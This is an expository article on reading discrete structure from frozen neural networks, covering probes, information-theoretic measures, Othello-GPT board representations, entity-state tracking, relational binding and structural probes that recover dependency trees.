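# Reading Discrete Structure from Frozen Neural Networks

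## What it means to read a frozen model

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs serve some purpose, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody decides in advance where among the network's numbers a noun should show up, or whether it should show up at all, so researchers have to look. Reading discrete structure from a frozen network means leaving the trained weights unchanged, recording the vectors of numbers that the network computes for its inputs, and recovering from those vectors something that has separate values or parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, dates such work back to at least the early 1990s, when researchers extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks. It flourished between 2016 and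 2019, mostly on questions of grammar.

The simplest discrete structure is a category, such as noun or verb. *Love* is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love chess". A board position assigns one category to each square, which in Othello is empty, black or white. A syntax tree records which word depends on which. In "greed can blind love", *greed* and *love* both depend on *blind*, one as its subject and the other as its object. Speech is made up of sound units, and "pat" and "bat" differ only in the first. A machine state summarizes the input so far, keeping what the machine needs to process the rest. A machine that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s needs only two states, even and odd, and is in the odd state after reading 1101.

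### From an input to activations

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which is one round of computation with its own weights. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds two things to the vector at each position. Attention brings in a weighted mixture of information from other positions. A multi-layer perceptron, which is a small network in its own right, then transforms each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the vectors after layer $\ell$ as

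$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The vector at one position after one layer is an activation. Ten tokens and 24 layers give 240 of them. The table entry for *love* is the same in "love is blind" as in "greed can blind love", so it cannot show whether the word is subject or object. Attention has to bring that in from the neighbours.

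A transformer designed for language can also process images if its first step is changed. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut a picture into small square patches and fed the patches in sequence to a transformer. To turn each patch into a token, the program lists its pixel values in a row and computes a vector of weighted sums from them. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) notes that the rest of the language architecture carried over unchanged.

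For video, each patch also spans time. V-JEPA 2 is a video model from Meta whose encoder, the part that turns a clip into activations, learned by predicting the activations of hidden parts of clips from the visible parts. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) cuts each clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, so a clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels becomes 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 tokens. In the common "ViT-L" size, which *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) lists at 303 million weights and 24 layers, each token is a vector of 1,024 numbers, so one layer's activations for this clip contain about 2.1 million numbers. Many studies shrink these activations before doing anything else. For example, *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026), which tests whether a frozen V-JEPA 2 can help sort driving footage, averages all of a clip's vectors into one vector of 1,024 numbers.

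### Why researchers freeze the weights

Freezing means that nobody updates the weights while the study runs. The same input then gives the same activations each time, so researchers can push a dataset through the network once, write the activations to disk and do everything else on the stored vectors. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) works this way with image networks: one extraction per network and dataset, after which each probe trains in under an hour. (A probe is a readout with parameters of its own, fitted to predict some property from activations; a linear probe computes only weighted sums of their coordinates.)

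Disk space for storing activations is the main expense in reading a frozen model. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of tools for studying Google's Gemma 2 language models, the activations of 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model filled about 100 tebibytes, but storing them was still cheaper than recomputing them for every training run. The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. On real hardware, the same input also doesn't always give the same activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a rerun did not always reproduce the stored activations within the preset tolerance, though the differences changed the accuracy of already fitted probes by at most 2.22 percentage points.

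Apart from convenience, researchers freeze an encoder so that they can attribute what a readout finds to what the encoder already held. Suppose a researcher trains an encoder and a readout together to tell grasping from pushing in video clips, and the pair succeeds. That training may have changed the encoder's weights to create the distinction, so the success is not evidence of what the encoder held before. Freezing the encoder rules this out. Liu (2026) relies on this in *Probing the Latent World*, which reads V-JEPA 2 through a codebook, a finite set of reference vectors to which the readout matches each activation. Because V-JEPA 2 is frozen, it cannot adapt to the codebook.

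The size of the effect is measurable. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained in full to find who did what to whom in a sentence with a linear probe on the frozen layers of the same model. With F1 as the accuracy score, the share of the ability that was there already is

$$\frac{F1_{\text{frozen}} - F1_{\text{random}}}{F1_{\text{full}} - F1_{\text{random}}}.$$

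With invented scores of 10 for the random baseline, 50 for the frozen model and 90 for the fully trained one, the share is one half. The main comparison does not freeze the whole model. It lets the table of starting vectors change, because the input format uses a token that did not serve as a separator in the model's original training, and those changes affect what the frozen layers compute. The study therefore adds a stricter test that updates only the separator's vector and the readout.

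Freezing the encoder does not freeze the readout, which usually has trained parameters. The standard evaluation of V-JEPA 2, for example, puts a four-layer network trained on labels on top of the frozen encoder. In the extreme case Liu points to, a language model attached to a frozen encoder can describe a scene fluently from its knowledge of language, even when the activations hold little information about the scene. Matching vectors to a codebook with a fixed number of references also forces them into clusters whether or not clusters exist, as Liu's own paper indicates. Liu's conclusion that any structure in the codebook is "attributable entirely" to the encoder, because the codebook uses no labels, is therefore too strong.

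A probe can extract information from a network that has learned nothing, so successful decoding does not show that training put the structure there. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* fitted linear probes to networks with random weights, after injecting a signal into their activations. In one setting, the probes scored 20.6 to 28.9% on fresh text with numbered sentences, but only 11.1 to 12.2% on the same text without the numbering. What a probe extracts can therefore depend on formatting. Researchers use control tasks, which have arbitrary labels, to measure how much a probe can learn by itself.

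### Entropy and mutual information

How much does an activation reveal about a label? Information theory offers a unit for the answer. The entropy of a label $T$ is the average surprise at its value,

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log p(t),$$

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. One bit is about 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy $H(T\mid R)$ is the average surprise that remains for someone who has seen $R$, and the mutual information is the difference, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$.

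Take 100 words, half of them nouns and half verbs, and look at whether one coordinate of each word's activation is positive or negative:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 40 | 10 |
| Verb | 10 | 40 |

Before the coordinate is known, noun and verb are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. If the coordinate is positive, the label is noun with probability 0.8, and if it is negative, the label is verb with probability 0.8. In both cases the remaining entropy is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, which is 0.722 bits or 0.500 nats. The coordinate therefore provides 0.278 bits, or 0.193 nats, of information about the label. Guessing the label from the coordinate is right 80% of the time, although the coordinate removes only about 28% of the uncertainty.

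Nobody knows the true probabilities for real activations, so a probe has to estimate them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) did this for parts of speech with a multilingual version of BERT, a language model from Google. Apart from sampling error, a probe's cross-entropy (its average surprise on new data) is at least the true conditional entropy, so subtracting it from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe's cross-entropy was 0.23 bits with BERT's activations, only 0.16 bits lower than the 0.39 it reached with a baseline that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of the rest of the sentence.

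### What processing can and cannot add

An activation is the result of a fixed computation on the input, and this puts a ceiling on what it can hold. Write $X$ for the input, $Z = f(X)$ for the activation and $Y$ for the label. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X).$$

Since $X$ determines $Z$, the two together carry exactly as much information about $Y$ as $X$ alone, so $I(Y;X) = I(Y;X,Z)$. The right-hand side splits into $I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X\mid Z)$, where the second term is the information $X$ adds about $Y$ once $Z$ is known. That term is never negative, so $I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$.

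Activations never hold more information about a label than the input does, and in language models they may hold exactly as much. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard text-generating transformer with smooth components, random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one. They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly from the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small. The result covers only real sequences of tokens, and *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the same networks are not invertible for arbitrary inputs. The result also does not extend to vision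 models, and averaging 2,048 video vectors into one may lose information that no later step can recover.

Pimentel and colleagues concluded from the same inequality that if the activations determine the sentence, a perfect probe would find as much syntax in them as in the raw text, and so would be measuring the language instead of the network.

Their own figures suggest how to resolve this. In Finnish, the probe left 0.25 bits of uncertainty with BERT's activations and 0.19 with the fixed word vectors. If the activation determines the word, as they assume, the true uncertainty cannot be higher with the activations than with the word vectors. The measured uncertainty was higher because the probe had limited training data and could not extract all the information in the activations. Mutual information describes an ideal observer, who already knows how every possible input goes with every label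 and has unlimited time to compute. Real readouts and the later layers of the network have limited knowledge and limited computation.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the limitation into the definition. Choose a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, let $H_{\mathcal V}$ be the lowest average surprise that any member can reach, and define

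$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. For smaller families the data-processing inequality fails, as it should, because processing can make information usable. An encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, but a reader who cannot break the code can't use that information until someone decrypts it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) resolves a wider puzzle in a similar way. AlphaZero mastered board games by playing against itself, starting with only their short rules. It learned almost nothing by the classical measures, but a great deal from the perspective of an observer with limited computation.

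The useful question is therefore how accessible the information in an activation is to each family of readouts. A failed probe does not show that the information is missing.

### Decodable, grouped, used

Researchers make three different claims about structure in activations, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. A property is decodable if a probe from a stated family can predict it from held-out activations. It is grouped if the activations form clusters that match its values, with gaps between them. It is used if the model's output depends on it.

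Suppose 10,000 activations are spread evenly over a disk, with label A on everything left of the vertical centre line and label B on everything to the right. The label is decodable, since a linear probe gets almost every point right. But the points form no groups, because they lie as densely along the line as anywhere else. A clustering algorithm told to find two clusters may cut the disk along any diameter, and if it cuts horizontally, its clusters carry no information about the label. Liu describes V-JEPA 2 similarly, with different kinds of action sharing a common core of activations and differing by degree, without categorical boundaries.

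Representations can also form groups without being linearly decodable. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) illustrates this with four well-separated clusters, for red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, placed so that no straight line separates red from blue. A linear probe for colour scores 50%, which is chance, although each cluster has a single colour. A more flexible probe would find the colour easily, so "decodable" means little unless one specifies the family of probes.

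Suppose the later layers use only a point's height on the disk. Then the difference between A and B doesn't affect the output, however well a probe tells them apart. Barez and colleagues warn of such "leftover" information, which earlier processing produces but no later step accesses. A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than the label. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a grammar probe that identifies individual words and gets their categories as a by-product. To find out whether the model uses the label, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by moving a point across the centre line at the same height while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

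## Linear probes for categories, boards and world states

The most common way to test whether a property is decodable is to fit a linear classifier to the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the "linear classifier probe" to see what each layer contributes to a network. Each probe picks one category from a short list. Researchers have since used dozens or hundreds of probes together to read whole board positions and the contents of imaginary boxes, with mixed results.

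### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model separates nouns from verbs. The researcher chooses a layer and a position, say layer 6 at the last token of each word, runs labelled sentences through the frozen model and stores each activation $h$ with its label. The probe computes a score for every label and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(y=k\mid h)=\frac{e^{w_k\cdot h+b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h+b_j}},$$

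or $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$ for short, where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$. Each label has its own direction $w_k$ in the space of activations, and its score grows as $h$ lies further along that direction. With two labels, the probe answers "noun" whenever the noun score is higher, so the border between the two answers is flat. A linear probe can weigh coordinates against each other, but it cannot multiply them together.

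Fitting means choosing $W$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the $N$ training examples. The second is regularization, a penalty on large weights, which matters because activations have many coordinates. In 512 dimensions, a hyperplane can split 513 points into any two groups, unless the points all happen to lie on one hyperplane. Without this penalty, a probe could therefore score 100% on 500 randomly labeled training words.

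A probe should be judged only by its score on held-out data, and related items must stay on the same side of the split. If *chess* appears in both the training and the test sentences, the probe can classify the test sentence correctly by recognizing the word. For data drawn from documents or games, it is safe to hold out whole documents or whole games.

The best layer to probe depends on the label. Alain and Bengio found that categories became steadily easier to separate linearly with depth, and argued that this happens because the last layer has to separate them linearly to produce the network's output. For properties the network does not output, the best layer is often in the middle, so researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer.

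### Sixty-four squares

An 8 by 8 board with three possible contents per square has $3^{64}$ conceivable states, about $3\times10^{30}$. That is too many for one classifier with a class for each state, but 64 three-class classifiers, one per square, can cover them all.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tried this on Othello-GPT, a small transformer they trained only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or any description of the board. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The network has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied at the start of the game.

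After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with one particular move out of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

The board is a demanding target for a probe. Whether a square is occupied depends in a simple way on the list of moves, since a disc never leaves the board, but its colour depends on every flip since. Linear probes for black, white and empty did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer and about 27% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then fitted nonlinear probes, each a small network with one hidden layer. Their error fell to 1.7% at layer 7, against 26.2% on a randomly initialized network, and the paper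 concluded that the representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". (With the untrained network already at about 74% accuracy, the floor for judging these scores is high.)

One weakness of the experiment is that Li and colleagues split pairs of activations and square states at random, which can put one position in the training data and the next position from the same game, with a nearly identical board, in the held-out data. This probably made little difference, since Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested on 1,000 whole held-out games and list a similar best score, 98.7%, for the nonlinear colour probes.

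The linear colour probes seem to have detected the empty squares and little else. About 53% of the squares are empty on average, so a probe that always recognized an empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right 53% + 47%/2 ≈ 76% of the time. The linear colour probes scored 75% in one paper and nearly 80% in the other.

### Mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues kept the same network and changed the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move. Their best scores across layers were:

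| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the jump. Let $m$ be $+1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ for one that belongs to the opponent. Let $s$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, so its colour is

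$$c=s\cdot m,$$

with $+1$ for black. Suppose the activation contains $m$ and $s$ as two coordinates. A linear probe for $m$ just reads the first. A linear probe for $c$ would need weights with $w_1+w_2+b>0$ and $-w_1-w_2+b>0$ for the two black cases, which together force $b>0$. The two white cases, $w_1-w_2+b<0$ and $-w_1+w_2+b<0$, force $b<0$. No such probe exists. A nonlinear probe with a few hidden units can compute the product without trouble, which is why the colour probes worked as soon as they had a hidden layer.

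The same argument implies that separate linear colour probes for black's turns and white's turns would have succeeded, because $s$ is constant within each group. The information was linearly encoded, but a single linear probe trained on colour labels across all turns could not recover it.

The relative labels suit the game because its rules are the same for both sides. A network that represents "mine" and "yours" can compute legal moves one way for both players, instead of needing separate computations for black and white. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's.

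Whether a representation is linear therefore depends on which labels are used. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical neuron in a network that computes gravity. If the neuron's value is the square of a distance, it represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, and Newton's law uses the square. A failed linear probe is thus a reason to try other labels. However, someone who tries enough labels will eventually find one that a linear probe can read but the network doesn't use. That worry is small here, because pushing activations along the "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions changed the predicted moves as expected.

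The probes also show roughly how the network computes part of the board. It in effect represents "empty" as "not yet played". A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention and 98.9% just after it. The attention heads copy earlier moves to the current position, and their output points almost opposite to the "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite).

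High accuracy per square can still leave a fair number of boards wrong. If errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would get all 64 squares right on $0.996^{64}$, or about 77%, of boards. The errors are concentrated near the end of the game. From about move 30 on, the correct legal moves increasingly often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network uses a shortcut because it doesn't need the full board at that stage or because the full board is hard to compute.

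### Does the result carry over to other networks?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hazineh and colleagues that found linear representations of the Othello board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and stronger ones in deeper networks. Singh and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, using facts about the board to predict each neuron's value with decision trees of depth at most four. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree explained more than 70% of the variation. The other neurons may follow longer rules, or nothing that resembles a rule.

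The evidence from larger language models is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't come from fitting a probe for each square. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven models on Othello moves, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 at about 7 billion weights each. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The paper then looks for a linear map from one model's last-layer activations to another's and measures how well the directions agree after mapping. Cosine similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, which the paper presents as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

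Two models could agree because both represent the latest move or the number of moves so far, and a map between models does not show what they have in common. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and at that stage they still predicted illegal moves 27 to 38% of the time on random games. The paper's "99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding" is not comparable to the 99.6% of the square-by-square probes because it measures something else. The larger models do clearly share Othello-GPT's ability to play legally.

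### Reading a described world

Unlike a board, which has the same 64 squares in every game, a text can introduce any number of people and things. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether activations represent the situation a text describes, including facts the text doesn't state. They used BART and T5, language models whose encoders compute each token's activations using the words both before and after it.

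In Alchemy, the first of their two test worlds, a text lists the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The probe had to predict a beaker's final contents from the activations of the words describing its initial contents. If the second beaker starts with two units of green and later loses one, those words still give the old amount, so a correct answer has to come from information that attention has carried back from the instructions.

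Li, Nye and Andreas put each candidate fact into words, such as "the second beaker has 1 green", ran it through the same encoder and averaged the activations. The probe then applied a linear map to the beaker's own activation and chose the candidate with the largest dot product, so it did not need a separate set of weights for every possible fact. The second world, TextWorld, is a text adventure with rooms, doors and containers. There, the probe classified each fact as true, false or unknown.

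The table shows, for T5, the percentage of individual entities and of complete states for which every fact was right. The row for random weights gives the best result from several untrained networks.

| | Alchemy: beakers | Alchemy: states | TextWorld: entities | TextWorld: states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
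| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

Li, Nye and Andreas froze the top-row model for probing only after training it further on texts from the same world. The extra training explains little of the accuracy on individual entities, since T5 without it (second row) did nearly as well on them, though much worse on complete states.

T5's training gives only a small gain on Alchemy. The probe gets 75.5% of beakers right with trained T5 and 64.9% with an untrained network. Alchemy has seven beakers, and $0.755^7$ is about 14%, so T5's low score for complete states is roughly what independent errors would produce. BART gets 75.0% of beakers right but only 7.6% of complete states, which is worse than independent errors would produce. TextWorld shows a clearer gain over every baseline.

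The idea that each entity's state is stored in the words for that entity fits Alchemy much better than TextWorld. In Alchemy, reading a beaker's contents from the words for a different beaker worked barely better than always guessing the most common contents. In TextWorld, reading an entity's state from mentions of another entity lowered the score by only 1.4 points with T5.

### Boxes whose contents change

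Most current language models process text from left to right, so their internal representations of the words that introduce a beaker cannot include information from later instructions. Any up-to-date record of the world must therefore be stored elsewhere in the model's representations. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record, mainly in CodeLlama-13B. Their texts list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being added, removed or moved, and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

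At that final "the", they fitted two sets of 100 linear probes, with one probe per object in each set. Each global probe predicted which of the seven boxes held its object, or that none did. Each local probe predicted only whether its object was in the box that the last sentence is about. Because most objects are absent from any given text, a probe can score well by always predicting that its object is in no box, so the team also measured accuracy on mentioned objects alone. On those, the global probes stayed below 30% (chance is about 12%), while the local probes came close to 90% (chance is about 50%).

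So the activation holds information about the contents of the box in question but little about the other six. Tang and colleagues also checked whether the model applies the changes one at a time from layer to layer. If it did, the box's earlier contents would be easiest to decode in earlier layers, but they were not. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once it reaches the question.

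A negative result from linear probes deserves some suspicion after Othello, where probes trained with the wrong labels missed a nearly perfect board. "Which box is this object in?" may likewise be the wrong question for a probe. The model could have answered about any box, so it must still have access to information about the others, which is spread over earlier tokens where attention can retrieve it. But the team also failed to find running totals at the words that describe each change, which makes a hidden record less likely. The contrast with Othello-GPT may come from the training task. Othello-GPT needs most of the board after every move to predict which moves are legal, while a language model needs the contents of Box 4 only when a text brings them up.

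Removal was harder to explain, since the model must avoid an object that the text has mentioned. Tang and colleagues fitted 700 probes, one for each object-box pair, to classify the pair as absent, present or removed. They could decode a "removed" tag at both the object word and the box number. Edits to the activations indicated that the model uses only the object's tag, which does not depend on the box.

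This predicts that if a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, a model with a tag on "hat" will lose the hat from Box 3 as well, though Box 3 should not change. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of such texts, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. When the text described removing an object and then putting it into another box, CodeLlama failed to list it 62% of the time and Llama only 1%. The original test texts had never exposed the flaw because each object occurred in only one box, so removing it from that box was the same as removing it from the world.

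### Which attribute belongs to whom

Suppose four probes detect "CEO", "nurse", "Canada" and "Singapore" in a text. Their outputs do not show who lives where. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives a more worrying case, in which a system with the concepts *kill* and *humans* active may represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Chalmers argues that interpreting a system therefore requires identifying whole propositions and the system's attitude to them, such as whether it treats them as facts or as goals.

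Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used what they call propositional probes to extract propositions, but not attitudes towards them, from a model's activations. The probes first identify words that name people, jobs or places. They then compare these words within a binding subspace, a small set of directions along which words that belong together have similar activations. The output is a list of statements, for example that the CEO lives in Canada.

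In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) extended the idea to texts that give several facts about each entity. They numbered entities and relations in order of appearance. If a text says where a table was manufactured and then that a brush was designed in France, the brush is entity 2, "designed in" is relation 2, and *France* belongs in cell (2, 2) of an imaginary grid. They took the activations of words like *France* from layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and fitted a linear regression that first compresses them to the few directions most related to the two numbers.

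In 13 arrangements of entities and relations, the regression explained about 95% of the variation in the numbers using only two to five directions. When Dai and colleagues plotted the activations along the top two directions, they saw a rough grid. The plot is better evidence of separate cells than the 95%, because a regression can predict a number just as well from a smooth gradient. The method also matched people to attributes in texts designed to elicit gender stereotypes. It was right in 95% of texts that fit the stereotype and 94% of those that went against it, which is above the average that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt reported for their probes.

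A regression could do well by picking up position in the text rather than cell numbers, because entities with higher numbers also come later. Dai and colleagues dropped or reordered some of the facts about the second and third entities, and regressions carried over between the original and altered texts still explained about 80% of the variation. This is decent evidence for the relation number but weaker evidence for the entity number, since the entities kept their order. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also landed close together, so the second axis reflects meaning as well as order.

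A regression fitted on texts about one subject, such as cities, did not reliably predict the numbers in texts about other subjects. The fit improved once Dai and colleagues shifted the activations by the average difference between the two subjects. But their formula computes a separate shift for every cell, which by construction moves each cell's average onto its counterpart, so the improvement only weakly supports their claim that the grids share a structure.

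### Several symbols from one vector

All the probes so far need a new set of weights, or at least a new comparison, for each fact. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, instead translate a model's activations into a single vector from which ordinary arithmetic can extract several symbols. They give each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, all $+1$ or $-1$. Random vectors of that length are nearly perpendicular to each other, so they are easy to tell apart. To bind two concepts, the method multiplies their vectors entry by entry, written $\odot$. To combine several pairs, it adds the products. "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to peso" becomes

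$$v=d\odot k+m\odot p.$$

Every entry of $m$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so $m\odot m$ is a vector of ones, and multiplying $v$ by $m$ undoes the binding:

$$m\odot v=m\odot d\odot k+p.$$

The first term resembles none of the 2,996 concept vectors. The second is the vector for *peso*, which comes out as the closest match. (The method also keeps only the sign of each entry of $v$, which adds some noise.)

Bronzini and colleagues apply this to a language model by feeding it an analogy without the last word and compressing the last token's activations from the upper half of the layers into one vector. A three-layer network then converts that vector into $v$. Across six models, from GPT-2 to the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout, the procedure recovered the missing word 83% of the time on average. Llama 4 Scout's own top prediction was right only 8% of the time, partly because the model often predicted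 a space first.

The paper takes such gaps as a sign that models hold answers that they fail to output. The probe could instead have supplied the answers itself. The converting network has 55 to 71 million weights, while a full set of linear probes for Othello-GPT has about 98,000. The test sentences also reuse the word pairs from the network's training and change only the phrasing, so the network could have learned there that Mexico goes with *peso*. Bronzini and colleagues ran control tests for this problem, but acknowledge that they could not measure how well their precautions worked.

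On ordinary questions about Wikipedia articles, the cosine similarity between the predicted and intended vectors fell from 0.89 to 0.44. In that experiment the method added concepts together without binding them, so it could recover which concepts were present but not which ones belonged together.

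## Probes that recover syntax trees

In "She gave him good advice", *good* modifies *advice*, not *him*, though it is next to both. Linguists represent these grammatical links between words as a dependency tree. Since 2019, researchers have tried to recover whole trees from a network by measuring distances between its activations for different words.

### Counting distance in a tree

In a dependency tree, every word except the root (usually the main verb) depends on another word, called its head. Each link between a word and its head has a type. In *She gave him good advice*, the root is *gave*. *She* depends on it as subject, *him* as indirect object and *advice* as object, while *good* depends on *advice* as a modifier. A tree of $n$ words has $n-1$ links and no loops, so exactly one path connects any two words, and the distance between them is the number of links on that path. *Him* and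 *good* are next to each other in the sentence but three links apart in the tree, because the path between them goes through *gave* and *advice*.

The two kinds of distance can differ more in longer sentences. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the best-known method, uses the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." *Store* comes right before *was* but is four links away from it, while *chef* is one link away. Someone who went by word order alone would conclude that the store was out of food.

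Linked words are the pairs at distance 1, so the full set of distances shows which words are linked. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) includes a proof that distances and undirected trees determine each other. The distances do not show which of two linked words is the head.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix $B$ such that

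$$\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

approximates the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$, where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are their activations. The matrix is there because activations hold much besides grammar, so the distance between two whole activations need not match the tree. $B$ can discard the rest. To fit it, they took sentences with hand-checked trees and minimized

$$\sum_s\frac{1}{n_s^2}\sum_{i,j}\Bigl|d_s(i,j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Bigr|,$$

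where $d_s(i,j)$ is the true distance in sentence $s$ and $n_s$ is the number of words. Dividing by $n_s^2$, the number of word pairs, keeps long sentences from dominating. A single $B$ has to work for every sentence.

The predictions are never exact whole numbers, so a second step turns them into a tree. The table shows the true distances above the diagonal and invented predictions below it.

| | She | gave | him | good | advice |
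|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She** | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **gave** | 0.9 | – | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **him** | 1.3 | 1.1 | – | 3 | 2 |
| **good** | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | – | 1 |
| **advice** | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 | – |

The second step finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One algorithm goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and keeps each pair unless its words are already connected. Here it keeps good–advice (0.8), she–gave (0.9) and gave–him (1.1). It skips she–him (1.3), because those words are already connected through *gave*. Then it keeps gave–advice (1.4), which completes the tree. All four links are right, even though the predicted distance for she–him was far too low.

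If the prediction for him–good had been 1.2 instead of 2.4, the algorithm would have kept that pair and finished before it reached gave–advice. Three of the four links would still be right, but the tree would just link each word to the next.

### Why the distance is squared

Squaring looks like an arbitrary choice, but it suits trees. Give every link its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Put the root at the origin and place every other word by adding up the directions on its path from the root:

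$$\text{gave}=0,\quad \text{she}=e_1,\quad \text{him}=e_2,\quad \text{advice}=e_3,\quad \text{good}=e_3+e_4.$$

The difference between the vectors for *him* and *good* is $e_2-e_3-e_4$. By Pythagoras, its squared length is $1+1+1=3$, the number of links between the two words. The same holds for any two words in any tree, because the shared part of their paths from the root cancels and each remaining link adds 1.

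Ordinary distance cannot reproduce even this small tree. *She* and *him* are each at distance 1 from *gave* and at distance 2 from each other, so *gave* would have to lie exactly halfway between them. It would also have to lie halfway between *she* and *advice*, for the same reason. *Him* and *advice* would then both lie at the point opposite *she*, at distance 0 from each other instead of 2. Hewitt and Manning say they squared the distance because doing so consistently worked better.

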